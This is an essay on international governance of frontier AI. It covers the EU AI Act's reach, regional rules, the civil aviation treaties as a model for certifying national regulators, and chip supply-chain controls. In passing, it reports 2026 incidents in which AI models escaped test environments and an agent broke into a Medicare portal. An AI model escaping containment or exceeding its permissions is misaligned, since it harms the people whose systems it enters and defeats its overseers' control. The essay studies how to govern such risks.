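The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it is disputed whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays both statements, adds that the attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU.

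Article 55 gives the Commission some support. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar case, which would treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment. This argument is strongest for a model that the company has since sold in the EU. If the company never released the model, it is harder to argue that the duty applied.

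The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. An agent that breaks out of its test environment does not fit that definition easily, so a court may have to decide whether the exemption applies.

Even the Commission's reading would leave out the Medicare breach, unless it also affected the EU market. A developer can also keep a model outside the Act's scope by using it only internally. For example, an American company might train a model far above the threshold and use it only in the United States, to write code and design its next model. Because the company has not placed the model on the EU market, the Act does not require it to test the model, secure it or tell the Commission that it exists. If the company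 later sells a smaller model in Europe, the Act covers the smaller one.

Even within the EU, the rules may not cover a model that its developer uses internally. The Act's preamble says they should not apply if the model serves purely internal processes, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. The EU can therefore regulate access to its market much better than the race to build more capable models.

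### The Brussels effect on frontier models

EU law can change how companies behave outside Europe, even where it doesn't apply. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". Companies that must follow strict rules in the EU often follow them everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several. Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for the effect: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a target that cannot move out of the regulator's reach, and a product that is costly to make in different versions.

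In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the draft AI Act. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change their products worldwide, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law. They tentatively expected both for parts of the Act, and thought the *de facto* effect especially likely for large American companies with high-risk systems. The Omnibus has postponed the rules for those systems, so nobody can properly test that prediction before the end of 2027. The rules for general-purpose models, which the EU added after the first draft, offer an earlier test.

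The EU has about 450 million people, many of them able to pay for AI. Most of the large American developers signed the code when they could have left, which suggests they consider the market worth the cost of complying. That could change if the Commission held back a frontier model for several months, because the developer might lose more from the delay than from a fine.

**Regulatory capacity.** The AI Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 outside experts, which met on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The Commission is building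 secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Staff numbers are part of the problem, but a regulator also has to know what to look for. Before August, the EU depended on what developers chose to show it. For example, its cybersecurity agency could examine Anthropic's advanced Mythos model because Anthropic offered access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission can now require access, but it still has to find out about a model or an incident first. Its expert panel has warned that many incidents may go unreported.

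The Act's rules are strict, but their effect depends on whether the Commission is willing to enforce them against American companies. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July 2026, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Schwab and colleagues summarise Anton Leicht's argument that this kind of pressure makes enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The Google fine is some evidence that the Commission will act despite the pressure, but recalling a leading American model would be a much harder decision.

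The Act covers developers who serve customers in Europe, so a developer cannot escape it by moving its headquarters or data centre. It can, however, delay a European release or leave Europe out. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU at the end of February 2025, more than eleven weeks after its American launch. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released that April, gave no rights to companies based in the EU or to people living there, though they could use products that others built with the models.

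Both cases show that a developer can release a model elsewhere first, or leave Europe out, which weakens the EU's influence on how developers build their models. Neither shows that the AI Act kept a model out of Europe, since the duties for general-purpose models did not apply until that August and Meta had earlier clashed with European regulators over privacy.

**Different versions.** People disagree most about this condition. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's (2026) argument that AI rules are easier to split by market than privacy rules were. To comply with the EU's privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and handled personal data, and then had no reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation. Christoph says frontier models may be an exception if the EU requires changes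 to the model itself and specifies them early enough.

Iradukunda (2025) thinks the exception covers most of what matters and expects signatories to follow the code worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

Some of the EU AI Act's duties affect how a developer handles a model everywhere, while others can be limited to the EU. A developer that tests a model for skill at making weapons can use the results in every market. Securing only the European copy would not protect the model from theft, since a thief could take an identical copy from a data centre in Texas. But the developer can easily limit incident reports to the EU, or switch off a feature there. When Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, for instance, it offered only text chat, without the image tools available elsewhere.

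It is also hard to tell whether the EU caused the practices that companies now follow everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities by the end of 2023, before the Act was law. The code may contain what the leading developers already did, and Downs and his colleagues raised the same objection about treaties. If so, the code would matter most for developers that had done less and for any company that wanted to abandon its own promises.

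### Laws that copy the Act, and laws that do not

Some governments have borrowed from the Act without copying its rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also attaches safety duties to systems above a compute threshold. Japan's 2025 law, by contrast, promotes AI and contains no fines. California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others (2026), which finds that neither this category nor the law's "catastrophic risk" has a direct counterpart in the EU regime. A developer could therefore have to report an incident in one jurisdiction but not the other.

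Their own study is the most detailed record of how far such rules have spread. It maps twenty "middle powers", defined as jurisdictions without a frontier developer that still influence how others sell and use AI. The EU is one of them. The study covers laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills up to 30 July 2026, and records each jurisdiction's provisions, or lack of them, in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning certain systems or uses, and reporting serious incidents.

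Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven covered all four, though only five had more than one provision in each. Only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law, and three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

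Similarly, the bans address what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on using AI for fraud lets authorities act once someone attempts fraud, while a ban on models with a certain capability could apply before anyone used them. Many middle powers are also building bodies to evaluate AI, but almost none of them can act on what they find.

The figures come from a working paper and count provisions without measuring their effect, so one strong law could matter more than ten weak ones. Even so, they offer little evidence of a strong *de jure* Brussels effect, in which other governments model their laws on the EU's. Other governments have adopted much of the EU's vocabulary, but few have adopted the binding duties on developers that make the Act unusual.

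Leicht concludes that middle powers should focus on how people and companies use AI, since they cannot control how developers build it. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can do more, by closing gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. Australia's plan to require outside evaluation and prompt incident reports would be an example if its parliament passes it.

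### Voluntary rules in Southeast Asia and Africa

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has issued guidance on AI rather than law, and companies that ignore it face no penalty from ASEAN. Its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) sets out seven principles for companies, including transparency, fairness and human-centred design. It recommends that companies decide how closely people need to supervise an AI system based on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. A 2025 supplement covers generative AI.

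ASEAN would have struggled to do what the EU did. Its members decide by consultation and consensus, so one government can block a common rule, and no ASEAN court can enforce a regional law against companies. The members range from Singapore, which already had its own AI guidance and wanted to attract investment, to countries with few people trained to regulate AI. ASEAN has more people than the EU but an economy about a fifth as large, so a threat to close its market would matter less to a frontier developer, and no ASEAN body could make that threat on behalf of all members.

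The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is a development plan for 2025 to 2030 that encourages the union's 55 members to write national strategies, train people, and invest in data and computing. It also covers risks, but leaves the rules to each state. For many African governments, the more urgent problem is that AI may bring them few benefits. A strict law on frontier models would do little to change that, and these governments have no frontier developers at home to regulate.

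A binding African treaty would probably have taken much longer. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it entered into force only in 2023, after fifteen states had ratified it. The union has a human rights court, but no body like the European Commission that can fine AI developers across the continent.

Some governments may go further than their regional organisations. Schwab and colleagues find that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers. If those drafts become law, each country will have only access to its own market as leverage when enforcing them against foreign companies. The African Union could help by agreeing on a common incident report or by pooling its members' few experts, and neither would require a court.

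## Civil aviation, and how frontier AI differs from it

The EU can set conditions for companies that sell in its market, but it has much less power over a model that a foreign developer uses only in its own country. Civil aviation raised a similar problem a century ago, because each country had to decide whether to trust aircraft and pilots that another country supervised. Governments first made separate treaties, one centred on Europe and one for the Americas, and then replaced both with a global convention.

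### From two treaties to one

Allied governments drafted the first of these treaties at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919. A commission wrote it in seven months from French, British and American drafts, according to *The 1919 Paris Convention*, a history by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Article 1 of the *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919) recognised that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. The convention also set technical standards and created a permanent commission that could change them by a three-quarters vote that bound every party.

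The Paris Convention entered into force in 1922, and most of its parties were European. Two of its original rules discouraged other states from joining. Parties could give aircraft from non-party states only special and temporary permission to fly over their territory, and a voting formula guaranteed the main Allied powers a majority in the commission. Amendments in the 1920s softened both rules, but the United States never ratified the convention.

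The United States and twenty other American countries drew up the Havana Convention in 1928. It had no technical annexes and no permanent commission, so each party kept its own standards. The United States ratified it in February 1931, but American airlines did not depend on it. As the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission recounts, Pan American Airways negotiated its own landing rights in the Caribbean and South America and built airports there, so the American government did not have to offer foreign airlines similar rights in return.

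| | Paris, 1919 | Havana, 1928 | Chicago, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of airspace | Each state | Each state | Each state |
| Technical standards | Binding annexes | None in common | Annexes, but a state may declare differences |
| Permanent body | A commission | None | ICAO |
| United States | Never ratified | Ratified in 1931 | Ratified in 1946 |

The two systems could coexist while few aircraft crossed the Atlantic. By 1944, military transport aircraft were crossing it routinely, and airlines expected to do the same after the war. A flight from London to New York would take off in a country that applied the Paris rules and land in one that had never accepted them. The United States also had a large stock of transport aircraft and wanted foreign markets open to its airlines, which now gave it a strong interest in a global agreement.

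The governments that met in Chicago that November could not agree on who should fly which routes. The United States wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to regulate it. The governments left most of this dispute out of the convention and later traded routes in bilateral deals. The global treaty succeeded partly because it covered safety and navigation without settling the main commercial question.

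The Chicago Convention also stopped its parties from staying in an older system and using whichever rules suited them. Article 80 required each party to give notice that it was leaving the Paris or Havana convention, and Article 82 required parties to give up obligations that conflicted with the new treaty. But these clauses applied only to states that had decided to join, so longer routes and American support probably mattered more in getting states to join.

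The treaty entered into force on 4 April 1947, thirty days after Spain became the 26th state to ratify it. Until then, a provisional organisation operated under a separate interim agreement. The Soviet Union refused to attend the conference and joined the treaty only in 1970. Its absence did limited damage because Soviet airlines flew few routes to the West. The damage would be much greater if a state with frontier developers stayed out of an AI treaty for that long.

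### How the Chicago system works

Article 1 of the Chicago treaty (United Nations, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1948) repeats the Paris rule on sovereignty. A state can therefore refuse foreign aircraft, and much of the treaty sets the terms on which states let them in. Private and charter flights from other parties may generally enter without prior permission, but under Article 6 a scheduled airline service needs permission from each state it flies over or into.

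Article 3 limits the convention to civil aircraft. Aircraft in military, customs or police service need special permission to cross a border, and their governments promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil flights.

An aircraft can fly internationally only if the state where it is registered has issued or approved its certificate of airworthiness and its pilots' licences. Article 33 requires other parties to recognise these documents if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A country can therefore admit thousands of foreign aircraft without testing any of them. Article 32 also limits one form of regulatory arbitrage by letting a state refuse to accept pilot's licences that its citizens obtained abroad for flights over its own territory.

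ICAO's Council, which the member states elect, adopts the standards under Articles 37 and 54 and publishes them as annexes to the convention. Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the Council, so 14 states could adopt a standard when the Council had its original 21 members. The standard takes effect, normally within three months, unless a majority of all the parties register their disapproval. As with adjustments under the ozone treaty, no state has to ratify it.

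Unlike a party to the ozone treaty, a state can decline to follow an ICAO standard. Article 38 lets a state keep different rules if it notifies ICAO immediately, or within 60 days when ICAO has amended an existing standard. ICAO then tells every other party. Panama went further and signed the convention with a reservation that treated the annexes as recommendations only.

A government can choose lower airworthiness standards at home, but its aircraft then lose automatic recognition abroad. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that fell short of an international airworthiness standard when its home state certified it must carry a list of its shortcomings, and it can fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. An AI treaty could copy this rule by letting each country set its own tests for frontier models. A country whose tests differed from the common standard would have to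 publish the differences, and other countries would no longer have to accept its approvals.

The Chicago Convention also provides for cases where some parties reject an amendment. Under Article 94, the ICAO Assembly, where every member has a vote, can decide that a state that does not ratify an important amendment by a deadline ceases to be a party. This keeps all the parties under the same text, but the power would be risky in an AI treaty if the state that refused hosted half the frontier developers.

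### Audits and refusal of entry

The 1944 Chicago Convention gave ICAO few means of checking whether states followed its standards. ICAO's Council could report a breach to the other parties and decide a dispute if a state brought one. ICAO began mandatory safety audits of its members only in 1999, more than fifty years after the convention entered into force.

ICAO's auditors examine how well a government supervises aviation, including its laws, licensing and ability to resolve safety problems. ICAO publishes the results. If the auditors find that a government may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services, they can identify a "Significant Safety Concern". ICAO cannot ground the country's aircraft, but other states can refuse to let them in.

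The United States assesses for itself whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards. If an authority fails, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States, though in practice they can often keep existing flights but not add new ones. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the requirements for them meet ICAO's minimum.

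The EU adds a regional layer. Its aviation safety agency, EASA, certifies aircraft designs for all the member states and checks foreign airlines that want to fly there. The European Commission also keeps a list of airlines banned from operating in the EU, and can add a single airline or every airline that a particular government supervises. The EU can therefore be stricter than ICAO without leaving the global system. A global AI treaty could similarly set minimum standards and let the EU's AI Act go further.

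Countries do not always draw the same conclusion from an audit. In June 2015, ICAO publicly flagged a significant safety concern in Thailand. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The FAA lowered Thailand's rating that December, but the EU decided not to ban Thai airlines. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the higher rating until 2025.

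States also help others that fail ICAO's audits. After a 2016 audit raised a concern about Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved the concern. But its airlines stayed on the EU's banned list for years, because states do not have to open their airspace to every country that passes ICAO's audit.

The threat works mainly because most countries' airlines need a few large markets more than those markets need them. ICAO's contribution to aviation's safety record is harder to judge. In an interview for a study that proposes a similar system for AI, a senior British safety official gave much of the credit to national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together.

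### Certifying countries for AI

That study, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models, for compliance with common standards. Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified states and could also deny them advanced chips.

The proposal borrows from two bodies besides ICAO. The International Maritime Organization audits how governments supervise shipping, and foreign ports can delay, detain or refuse ships from a state that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, assesses whether governments have the right laws and whether they achieve eleven practical outcomes. Trager and colleagues would also assess AI regulators on outcomes, because a government can pass a good law and never enforce it.

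For frontier AI, they sketch three kinds of licence that each country would have to require:

| Licence | Example threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| To develop and release a model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance details of the training method, data and hardware, a risk assessment, and protection against copying |
| To operate as an AI company | A set amount of training compute | Secure systems and a record of following the rules |
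| To run a data centre | 1,000 specialised chips | An account of all chips bought, refusal of unlicensed customers, and reports of frontier training |

The thresholds were only examples in 2023, and the one for models is a tenth of the EU's current threshold for systemic risk. Companies would need the model licence before training, so it would apply even to systems they never intended to sell, which the EU AI Act mostly does not cover.

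A state would enforce the standards through its own trade law, allowing imports of an AI product only if every jurisdiction in the product's supply chain had a certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, states need the political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and each would prefer to leave the punishment to others. Under this rule, a certified state would have to restrict trade or lose its own certificate.

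A 2022 study of international treaties found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects. This supports the idea of including trade rules in an AI treaty, but perhaps less than it seems to. States may attach trade rules to treaties on subjects where they already want to cooperate, and those treaties might have worked without them.

*International AI Institutions* warns that proposals based on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules and adapt existing bodies, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose partly avoids this objection because it would not need a treaty. A group of aligned states could start it as a club, and each could refer to its certificates in domestic law.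 Trager and colleagues recognise that other states might see a club as less legitimate.

### One country's path through the system

Suppose a country called Arden has four large data centres and one company that trains frontier models. Several major economies have adopted the certification system. Arden passes a law that requires all three licences, then applies for a certificate.

The auditors find that the law meets the standard but that the regulator has three technical staff and has never inspected a data centre. They refuse the certificate. A company in a certified country that built medical software on Arden's model must replace the model or stop selling the software in certified markets. If the system includes export controls, chip suppliers in certified countries also stop shipping to Arden.

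Arden could build a larger regulator, but that would take time. Trager and colleagues would let it ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. Arden would still have to impose the penalties, so it passes a law requiring its ministry to act on the inspectors' findings within 30 days. It also adopts the trade restrictions against uncertified countries and receives its certificate. An uncertified neighbour that used to buy Arden's models now has a stronger reason to apply.

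Two years later, the inspectors find that Arden's company has trained a model without a licence. If the ministry fines the company and suspends its licence, Arden can keep the certificate. If the ministry does nothing, the organisation can withdraw the certificate, which would bring back the trade restrictions.

The company might stop selling abroad and use the new model only for its own research. An import ban would then have little effect on it. The loss of chips would still hurt Arden, but the company could run an existing model on the chips it already has.

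A larger country would be harder to discipline. If the United States lost its certificate, other countries would have to give up American models that many of their companies depend on, and American firms are also among the main suppliers of AI chips. In Barrett's terms, the other members' penalty would not be credible if imposing it did them more harm than good. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left, it could set off a chain of departures. Their system is therefore more convincing for countries like Arden, which need access to foreign markets and hardware, than for the countries where most frontier developers are.

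The auditors might also have little to certify at first. Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that domestic licensing, or something close to it, would emerge in the coming years. In countries where it has not, the auditors would have no licensing system to assess.

### What crosses the border, and who can stop it

Comparing frontier AI with aviation can be useful even though they differ in many ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and finds that many uses of the analogy do not require the two to be alike. The analogy can, for example, show why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. This is a good reason to study the Chicago system, but copying part of it requires that the conditions that make that part work also exist for AI.

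An aircraft arrives with a nationality mark, papers and a crew, and Article 16 of the Chicago Convention lets officials search it when it lands. A frontier model often stays in a data centre in its home country while customers abroad use it over the internet, so the receiving country has no equivalent object to inspect. The analogy still holds because inspectors can examine the model where the company trains and runs it, but a treaty would have to be designed differently. The receiving country would depend on the home country's regulator even more than it does in aviation.

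Whether a state can refuse entry to an AI depends on how the AI reaches it. If a company offers the AI as a service, the government can order the company to stop. Italy's data protection authority did this in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks until OpenAI made changes. Some users can get around such an order, but refusing entry to these services still works as a sanction because the company loses most of its legal sales.

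Refusing entry does not work for a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are free to download. Once people have copied the file, no authority can stop it at the border. Refusing OpenAI's products would not have kept its agent out of the Medicare portal either, because the agent broke in. In both cases, receiving states cannot protect themselves as they can in aviation, so the home state would have to prevent the release or contain the agent.

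Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, and say export controls would have to develop further to cover it. They also point to industries that trace a product through each stage of its supply chain because buyers cannot tell a certified version from an uncertified one. Forestry certification works this way for timber. Tracing could reveal that a product runs on an uncertified AI model, but it would be much harder to prove that an engineer had used such a model to help design a car.

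### Tests, accidents and the pace of change

Engineers can load an aircraft wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces they expect in flight. AI developers can test whether a model helps with a cyber attack, but a model that fails the test may still have the ability, because a better prompt or tool might bring it out. Such tests are therefore not enough to certify that a model is safe.

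Defenders can reply that states also set aviation standards before tests were mature. They agreed on the first common standards in 1919, sixteen years after the first powered flight, and revised them as engineering improved. Trager and colleagues also think some model tests are already usable, such as checking whether a system gives instructions for terrorism. Because AI tests are still immature, the first standards could require secure systems, outside testing and incident reports, and leave pass marks for particular capabilities until later.

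Accident data are also much weaker for AI than for aviation. Article 26 of the Chicago Convention requires the state where a foreign aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry if the accident involves death or serious injury, or indicates a serious technical defect. The state of registration can send observers and receives the findings. Regulators also know roughly how many flights take place, so they can calculate accident rates.

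The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The data come from an OECD monitor that relies on news coverage and includes all kinds of AI, not only frontier models. They do not show whether AI became more dangerous, was more widely used or simply attracted more press coverage.

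This difference is a reason to copy Article 26, with one change. Under a similar rule, Australia could have led an inquiry into the Medicare breach with American observers. But an aircraft's wreckage usually lies in the country where it crashed, while the records of an AI agent's actions are on its developer's computers, so the developer's home state would have to obtain those records and share them. Under ICAO's rules, the purpose of an accident inquiry is also to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. AI companies might report more openly under a similar rule, though it would not protect them from a separate prosecution.

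Aircraft also change slowly. The Chicago Convention exempted designs that manufacturers submitted within three years of a new airworthiness standard, and ICAO usually takes about two years to adopt a standard. In that time, developers might replace a frontier model several times.

Certifying the regulator instead of the model reduces this problem. An international standard could require the regulator to test every new frontier model, while the regulator chose the tests and updated them. Some common rules, such as compute thresholds, would still need frequent revision. Trager and colleagues note that a regulator could estimate how fast algorithms are improving from the compute developers used and their models' test scores, without learning the algorithms. The speed of AI is therefore a reason to leave the detailed rules to the regulator, but the case for common minimum standards still holds.

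### The worst case, rivalry and the few makers

The deadliest aviation accident, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied such accidents and regulators changed the rules. Governments could not use the same method for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the first disaster could kill far more people than all air crashes combined.

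Because of this difference, a system that waits for a failure and then excludes the state responsible cannot work for harm on that scale. Trager and colleagues' proposal to require a licence before training begins partly addresses this problem. Auditors would also have to check a country's licensing before its developers reached dangerous capabilities. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that some observers have asked whether more intrusive oversight might be necessary, including inspections of large data centres. For less severe harm, such as most break-ins by AI agents, countries could still learn from incidents as they do in aviation.

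States have a strong shared interest in common aviation standards, because an airline is worth little if its aircraft cannot land abroad. Trager and colleagues concede that the major powers' interests in AI are less aligned. They think a rival might use an audit to learn technical secrets. In their design, each country's regulator would inspect its own leading companies and give the international organisation only the information it needed to judge the regulator. This would better protect secrets, but it would also make it easier for a government to hide its companies' failures.

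Companies that sell AI in many countries share an interest in common rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certification can give them easier access to foreign markets and spare them duplicate compliance costs. International networks help countries accept each other's certificates for other products, but do not yet cover AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses membership in these networks as one measure of a country's capacity to cooperate on AI. Membership is a useful start, but it does not show that a country's certifiers can assess a frontier model.

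The difference in interests therefore changes what states could agree on. Common reporting and security standards would help companies sell abroad, and every major power has reason to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. A standard that slowed the leading developers would have much less support. Reserving some seats on the governing board for the most advanced AI states might make them more willing to join. The Chicago Convention similarly requires adequate representation on its Council for "the States of chief importance in air transport".

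Military rivalry is harder to address through treaty design. States were able to sign the Chicago Convention during a world war partly because it excluded military aircraft. Trager and colleagues would also exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They expect military arms control to be slower, and think civilian rules could be a testing ground for it.

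But a bomber and an airliner are separate machines, while the same frontier model can write business software and help plan a military operation. Under their definition, a commercial model would remain civilian even if a company later sold it to an army. A government could also avoid the rules by taking charge of the training itself. States could still agree on civilian safety standards, but following the civil aviation model would not stop a military race, because the exempt projects could be the ones that rivals fear most.

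One of the closer similarities between civil aviation and frontier AI is that a small number of companies lead each industry. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets, so many countries rely heavily on American and European regulators to approve the designs. Frontier AI has more leading developers, but still few enough that auditors could concentrate on a small number of regulators.

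Aviation also shows the risk of relying on another country's safety approval. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on its judgement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the EU followed a day later, both before the United States did. The EU then did its own review and let the aircraft fly again about two months after the FAA had.

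The concentration of makers therefore supports the analogy but changes what a certificate should require. Other countries should be able to question a leading regulator's approval before an accident, and some of them need enough technical staff of their own to do so. Countries also need to be able to manage without the product for a while. Airlines could fly other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded, and a country that suspended a frontier model would likewise need another model that its companies could use.

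## Chips and other scarce inputs: what a group of supplier states can control

The companies that train frontier models depend on a small number of suppliers. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the advanced chips, the memory attached to them and the machines that produce both. If those five governments agreed on who may buy these products, they could influence where anyone trains a frontier model, even if no other government joined the agreement.

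### From lithography machine to data centre

To make a chip, a lithography machine uses light to print a pattern on a disc of silicon, called a wafer. The densest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Foundries use these machines to manufacture chips designed by other companies, such as Nvidia. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that can supply data very quickly, and a packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. Companies then install the finished chips in data centres, often by the tens of thousands. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the research organisation Epoch AI tracks wafers, memory and packaging because AI has strained their supply.

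| Step | Main companies | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker |
| Fabrication for other companies | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5, 5.9 and 5.4 per cent of revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50, 33 and 18 per cent of revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
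| Chip design | Nvidia, Google and Amazon (United States) | Nvidia alone has over 60 per cent of total AI computing power |
| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (United States) | 71 per cent together, end of 2025 |

The foundry figures are estimates by the market research firm TrendForce, reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). They cover all chips, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and also gives Nvidia's share. The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI.

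Market shares in memory change faster. SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58 to 50 per cent in one quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the next quarter. Whichever leads, these two South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM. China's main memory maker, CXMT, had 9 per cent of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

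### Computing power by country, and a treaty that counts it

In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and counts all the AI computing power countries have acquired since 2022, gives the United States 72 per cent and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Epoch's data on Chinese clusters are lower bounds, since they include only systems Epoch could verify.

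If a frontier AI treaty copied the Montreal Protocol's weighted rule and needed ratification by states that together held two thirds of the world's AI computing power, the United States could block it alone. All the other states together would have 25 per cent on the 2025 figures and 28 per cent on the newer ones.

The United States could also satisfy the rule alone, since it holds more than two thirds, so in practice the treaty would enter into force if and only if the United States ratified it. China could neither block the treaty nor bring it into force. Negotiators who wanted a weighted rule to require China's membership would have to set the threshold above 90 per cent, so it would be simpler to name both countries in the text.

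If China had twice as much computing power as the newer estimate shows, the American share would be about 65 per cent. The United States could still block the treaty but could no longer bring it into force alone. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count chips by location or by owner, because a data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company.

### Why a few suppliers might be enough

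In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues for governing AI through its supply chain. Belfield writes that many steps in that chain have one to three companies, while each of the items with civilian and nuclear uses that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Frontier training also needs large, expensive and visible data centres. Belfield therefore thinks international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

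Each step in chip production depends on earlier ones, so a step's only supplier can stop everything after it. Without ASML's most advanced machines, a foundry cannot economically make the densest chips. Where several companies supply a step, all of them have to refuse to sell in order to block a buyer. If SK hynix and Samsung refused but Micron did not, the buyer would still get its memory, with some delay and at some extra cost.

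The United States has not needed a treaty to make other suppliers restrict sales. Since 2022, it has applied its export law to certain advanced chips that foreign companies, including TSMC, make with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own export controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, after American pressure.

A supplier arrangement also makes it easier to include Taiwan. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it probably could not join a global treaty open only to states. It can still control exports under its own law.

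Belfield would turn these controls into a "Secure Chips Agreement". Only countries whose regulation of frontier AI had passed an international check could import the most advanced chips, much as in the certification system that Trager and colleagues proposed. The first step would be to give each chip a unique number and record its owner in a register. Auditors would then follow chips from sale to data centre and inspect some at random. Later, features built into the chips could help show where they are or whether someone is using them for a training run that the government does not know about.

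Auditors can detect missing chips by inspecting a random sample. Suppose a data centre has registered 50,000 chips, and 5 per cent of them are missing. An auditor who asks to see 60 chips at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. This works only if the owner cannot choose the sample or swap the chips' serial numbers.

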